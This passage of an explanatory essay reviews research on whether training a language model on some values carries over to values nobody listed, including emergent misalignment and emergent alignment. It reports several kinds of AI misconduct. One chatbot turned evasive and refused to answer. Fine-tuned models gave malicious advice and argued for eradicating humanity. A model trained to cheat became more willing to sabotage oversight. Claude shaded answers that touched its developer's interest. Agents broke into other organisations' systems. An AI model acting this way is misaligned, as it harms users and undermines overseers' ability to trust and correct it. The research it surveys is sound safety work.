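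Most of the experiments use *fine-tuning*, a short round of extra training on a small set of examples after a model has learned from a vast amount of text. If fine-tuning on a few values also improves a model's behaviour on others, that supports Pope's hope that a broadly trained system would cover things nobody listed. If behaviour on the listed values improves at the expense of the rest, real systems are more like the ones in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

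### One principle instead of a list

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* how broadly a single general principle could shape a model's behaviour. Their method, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, replaces most human judgements with written principles. One model writes two answers to a question, and another picks the answer that better fits a principle. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a *preference model*, which can score any answer, and then train a chatbot to produce answers that score well.

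One preference model learned from principles against five specific traits: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on an identity of its own. A second, more general model learned from nine wordings of the idea "do what's best for humanity". On about a thousand test questions for each of nine related traits, the general model did nearly as well as the specific one for some traits. It did worst on self-identity, where it preferred the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

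The general version had an easier task than this suggests. Three of its nine wordings mention an AI's own interests or desires, and the questions it learned from were about similar traits. A better test used 500 pairs of answers where four crowdworkers had agreed which answer was less harmful in the ordinary sense, such as less abusive. Kundu and colleagues had not trained the general version on harms like these, but it picked the less harmful answer more often than a preference model trained on human feedback about helpfulness and harm. The five-trait version did worse than both. As larger models learned to spot the five traits, they became less accurate about ordinary harms.

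Helpfulness did decline steadily when Kundu and colleagues trained a chatbot on the general version's scores alone, with no data about helpfulness. After about 250 training steps, the chatbot grew evasive, telling people to consult human experts instead of answering. Crowdworkers eventually rated it lower even on harmlessness, because they had instructions to mark down evasive answers. When the researchers added human judgements of helpfulness to the preference model's training, the chatbot stayed helpful and was nearly as harmless as one trained specifically to avoid harm.

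Helpfulness is arguably part of what is best for humanity, so the principle implied it, but the preference model didn't capture helpfulness well enough to protect it.

Model size also mattered. On the trait questions, the general principle seemed to work only for the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). This is mildly encouraging for coverage, since current models are much more capable than those of 2023. But a more capable model still has to interpret "good for humanity", and Kundu and colleagues warn that its interpretation will depend on culture and probably vary by language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) takes up an important problem that *Specific versus General Principles* left open: the model may favour perspectives that are common in its training data, and developers may find this hard to detect before they release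 it. For example, the principle may not protect quiet if few writers mention it when they discuss the good of humanity.

### Ten basic values and one new risk

Another early approach started from a list of values that psychologists had already tried to make complete. Yao, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Value FULCRA*, used Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values, which include security, achievement, benevolence and self-direction. They collected about 20,000 answers from language models. GPT-4 labelled each answer as supporting, opposing or being unrelated to each of 58 more specific values, which the researchers grouped into the ten. People trained in psychology corrected the labels for the answers that GPT-4 labelled least consistently.

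Yao and colleagues claim that Schwartz's ten values can anticipate risks nobody has identified. Their evidence is a single example they call workplace manipulation. A user says their boss wants them to work extra at the weekend, and the chatbot calls this commendable and offers efficiency tips. Existing safety benchmarks had no category for this, but in terms of the ten values, the answer supports achievement and opposes self-direction and security.

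The example shows that a general list can describe a harm that no safety list had named, but the training method gives some reason to doubt that a model trained on the ten values would avoid that harm. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Alpaca-7B, with a reward that depended on how closely each answer matched a target. In their main experiment, they set the target to "support" for five values and to "no connection" for the other five, including self-direction. Because the reward counted mismatches, an answer that defended the worker's free weekend would lose as much reward on self-direction as an answer that undermined it.

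The resulting model was more harmless than one trained by the standard method on the same data, and about as good as one trained on five times as much. It also lost less helpfulness, though it did lose some. Training affected some values more than others. The model's average distance from the target fell by about half, from 1.00 to 0.51, when the target focused on security, but only from 0.83 to 0.79 when it focused on benevolence. Even a value on the list may therefore respond only weakly to training.

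### Bad advice about cars

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on a narrow task can damage values that don't appear in the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In some answers it told users to electrocute themselves, and in others it argued for eradicating humanity. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*.

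Insecure code is only one of many causes. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect advice on eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set, then asked each copy 44 questions meant to draw out bad behaviour. Training on incorrect advice in any subject made the model behave worse in general, while training on correct advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

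Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which is worrying because subtle errors are harder to spot when checking training data. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but for code, three quarters of the examples had to be bad. Rewarding a model for wrong answers had a similar effect, even though a reward carries far less information than a written example.

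Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, many of which people can interpret. One feature, normally most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Amplifying it in the original GPT-4o produced bad behaviour, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced that behaviour. They suggest that models learn to imitate many kinds of character from text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, who also behave badly in other ways.

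If this explanation is right, training on some values could also preserve others that nobody thought to specify. If a model learns to act as a character rather than to follow separate rules, training it to be honest and kind might strengthen a character who also cares about quiet and old buildings. But this works only if honesty and kindness tend to occur together with those other values.

### Do values come as a package?

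Some evidence suggests that they do. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, show that a model can learn to misbehave in just one area if training also penalises it for changing its behaviour elsewhere. Without that penalty, it learns to misbehave more generally. The general behaviour fits the training examples better, is less sensitive to small disturbances, and has more influence on the model's predictions for the kind of text it first learned from.

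Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute much of this picture in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation, and found that the fine-tuned model tended to give worse answers to closer questions. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the rank correlation between distance and bad behaviour averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that bad behaviour always decreased as distance increased. They also found no general direction of misalignment that transferred between fine-tuned models, and they argue that the effect differs fundamentally from a change of persona.

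Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also describe the damage as broad but uneven. They could partly predict a model's score on particular questions from its internal activity before the narrow training.

These findings are easier to reconcile than the explanations given for them. A model could have a general tendency towards bad behaviour that some questions trigger more than others. But the difference between the explanations matters for unlisted values. If good behaviour spreads mainly to situations that resemble the training data, it will be weakest in the unfamiliar situations that a powerful system is likely to create.

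The most detailed evidence on which values move together comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight openly available models on each of 13 data sets known to cause emergent misalignment. They then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 test items, leaving out items on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated

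$$\Delta=\frac{r_{\text{after}}-r_{\text{before}}}{1-r_{\text{before}}}$$

where *r* is the share of answers that show the behaviour. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every answer is now bad. For example, if deceptive answers rose from 50% to 71%, Δ would be 0.42. The table shows averages over the 13 data sets for five of the models.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Discrimination | Help with weapons of mass destruction |
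|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Fine-tuning affected some values much more than others, whereas the numbers in each row would be similar if values came as a complete package. Gemma-3-4B became much more deceptive but hardly more sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear). Gemma-4-31B looked nearly unharmed on average, although its honesty had fallen a lot. The models were already deceptive in 46% to 70% of their answers before fine-tuning, so deception rose from a high base.

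A short test can miss such changes. Many studies of emergent misalignment use the same eight questions and report one score. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions. In 68% of these pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours measured. Training on insecure code produced an average score of zero on the short test, yet discrimination rose by 0.18. A council that checked only a few values after each update could conclude that nothing had changed.

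Ministral lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so part of its decline may reflect a general loss of ability. Qwen3.8's apparent resistance may come from its unusual design, which meant that the fine-tuning method left much of its network unchanged. Each combination of model and data had only one training run. Still, the unevenness appears across so many models that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

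### Can good training spread too?

Several groups have looked for the opposite effect, often called emergent alignment. In a student project at Harvard, *some generalizations of emergent misalignment*, training on well-aligned answers about bioethics also improved answers about environmental policy, though the students call their results preliminary.

*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports a more careful test, starting with a model trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. Fine-tuning it on two narrow categories of safety, harassment and illegal activity, improved its behaviour across a broad safety benchmark. As a direct test of omitted values, the researchers also filtered certain categories out of the training data, and the model's behaviour improved in those too.

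OpenAI has reported a similar result on a larger scale. According to *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarding a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved its results on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the training domains.

Damaged models can also recover quickly. Wang and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and trained it further on about 120 examples of secure code, after which misaligned answers almost disappeared. Training it on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, although the advice had nothing to do with programming. But the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours also stayed above their original level.

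These results are evidence for coverage, but the omitted categories resemble the included ones. Harassment, illegal activity and most other safety categories involve requests that a model should decline. A model that just refused more requests would improve on many of them at once, without getting any better at respecting the value of friendship or old buildings. The recovery experiments also restore behaviour that GPT-4o already had, which is probably easier than teaching it a value for the first time.

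Domingues and colleagues' control group gives another reason for caution. For 12 of their 13 data sets, they also trained models on *good* answers to the same questions. By their measure, this had almost no effect on the eight behaviours overall. Honesty had plenty of room to improve, since about half or more of the models' answers to the honesty questions had been deceptive. Perhaps ordinary correct answers are too similar to what a model already produces, and good behaviour spreads only when the training examples express a value more clearly. The averages could also hide improvements in particular cases.

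Good behaviour that spreads may not survive further training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models whose initial training text differed in what it contained about AI. One, trained on extra material about alignment, behaved much better than the others at the start. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports, all four became misaligned, and the better start gave no meaningful resistance. In terms of Pope's three conditions for preserving something, the model had acquired good tendencies, but they did not persist.

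*Emergent Alignment* (2026) proposes building an ethical check into training so that good values carry over from each model to a stronger successor. It acknowledges that where people could not supply a rule separating ethical from unethical behaviour, the model should be expected to fail too. That may be too pessimistic about values that people can recognise in examples but can't put into words, though not about values that nobody holds yet.

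### When one value rises and another falls

Training a model on one value can make it worse at another, even when developers have specified both. In *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on human judgements of either helpfulness or harmlessness. Training for harmlessness made the model much less helpful, and training for helpfulness made it less safe.

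They wanted to know whether this conflict was unavoidable. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, and the list of changes for value *i* can be written as a vector, *θᵢ*. Developers can then combine several values by adding their vectors to the original model:

$$\pi(\omega)=\pi_{\text{base}}+\sum_i\omega_i\theta_i$$

*π* stands for a model's parameters, and *ωᵢ* is the weight on value *i*. Simple addition works badly when the changes for one value overlap with those for another. Xu and colleagues therefore added a training penalty that pushes each new vector to be statistically independent of the earlier ones. They also dropped the usual requirement that the weights add up to 1 and instead capped each weight at 1. The table shows the effect of both modifications, as scored by separate reward models.

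| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| Vectors combined in the usual way | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Freer weights only | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Independent vectors only | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| Both changes | 1.66 | 0.61 |

Because both values improved at every step, much of the original conflict seems to have come from the training method rather than the values. This result is useful to a council that has listed health and quiet and finds that training on one undermines the other.

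The method does less for a value missing from the list, because each vector needs its own set of human judgements. Xu and colleagues extended it to honesty by adding honesty to the list as a third value. They also choose the final weights by testing which combinations do best on the listed values, so a combination that harmed an unlisted value could still be chosen. Earlier methods that combine a separate reward for each value, including *Multi-Human-Value Alignment Palette* (2025), likewise need a reward model for each one.

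Emergent alignment depends on training for one value also improving others. If developers succeeded in making each value's changes independent, they might remove some of that benefit along with the conflict. None of these studies tested this.

An experiment with honesty suggests that values can be only partly connected. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty benchmark from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then pushed the fine-tuned model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty, which they had taken from the original model.

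Depending on the method, the honesty score rose to 74.6% or 79.4%, well above where it had started, and the rate of misaligned answers fell to 20.8% or 24.2%. Making the model more honest also improved its other behaviour, but more than half of the damage remained even though honesty had more than recovered. If other values are connected in a similar way, a council that strengthened the values on its list could expect some benefit for the rest, but not a full repair.

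### Knowing a value and acting on it

Most of these experiments measure what a model writes in answer to a question. Kundu and colleagues say they study *stated* desires and don't assume that a chatbot has real ones. In many of their questions, they asked the model whether a statement was something it would say. Their chatbots trained on the good of humanity answered "no" to almost every statement, including that immigrants should be welcome, because they declined to express opinions. A score from such a test is weak evidence of what the model would do if it managed a budget and a road network.

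A model's behaviour can differ from its stated values in ways that a standard test doesn't catch. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks. It showed 0% misalignment on their main test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

Publicly released models show subtler gaps. In notes on a podcast interview, Zershaaneh Qureshi describes research by Owain Evans, who co-discovered emergent misalignment. When users asked Claude, Anthropic's model, how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, it gave lower estimates if they said they might invest in Anthropic, but not if they mentioned Google or OpenAI. Claude could presumably explain why a financial answer should be impartial. Evans considers today's alignment impressive but nowhere near reliable enough for much more powerful systems, although he thinks the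 effects of good training may spread as those of bad training do.

The difference is more serious for agents that act on their own. *SEAM*, the benchmark of everyday hazards, found that agents recognised harms and committed them anyway. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also reported that agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. An agent that crosses a limit it was told about has disobeyed an instruction, and better enforcement might be enough to stop it. If everyone assumed the limit but nobody stated it, the case is closer to the council's problem, because the agent has only its own values to hold it back.

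None of the fine-tuning experiments puts much optimisation pressure on the values it omits, with the partial exception of the one in which the chatbot became evasive. Testers score a few typical answers, which provide little evidence about the rare errors that strong optimisation amplifies.

Domingues and colleagues' benchmark has roughly 400 items for each behaviour and collects ten answers to each open-ended question, which makes about 4,000 answers at most. If one answer in 10,000 sacrificed an unlisted value, the test would miss it about two times in three. At the same rate, a system that drafted a million plans for a city would produce about a hundred that sacrificed an unlisted value such as quiet. If that sacrifice raised a plan's score, the system would choose from those hundred.
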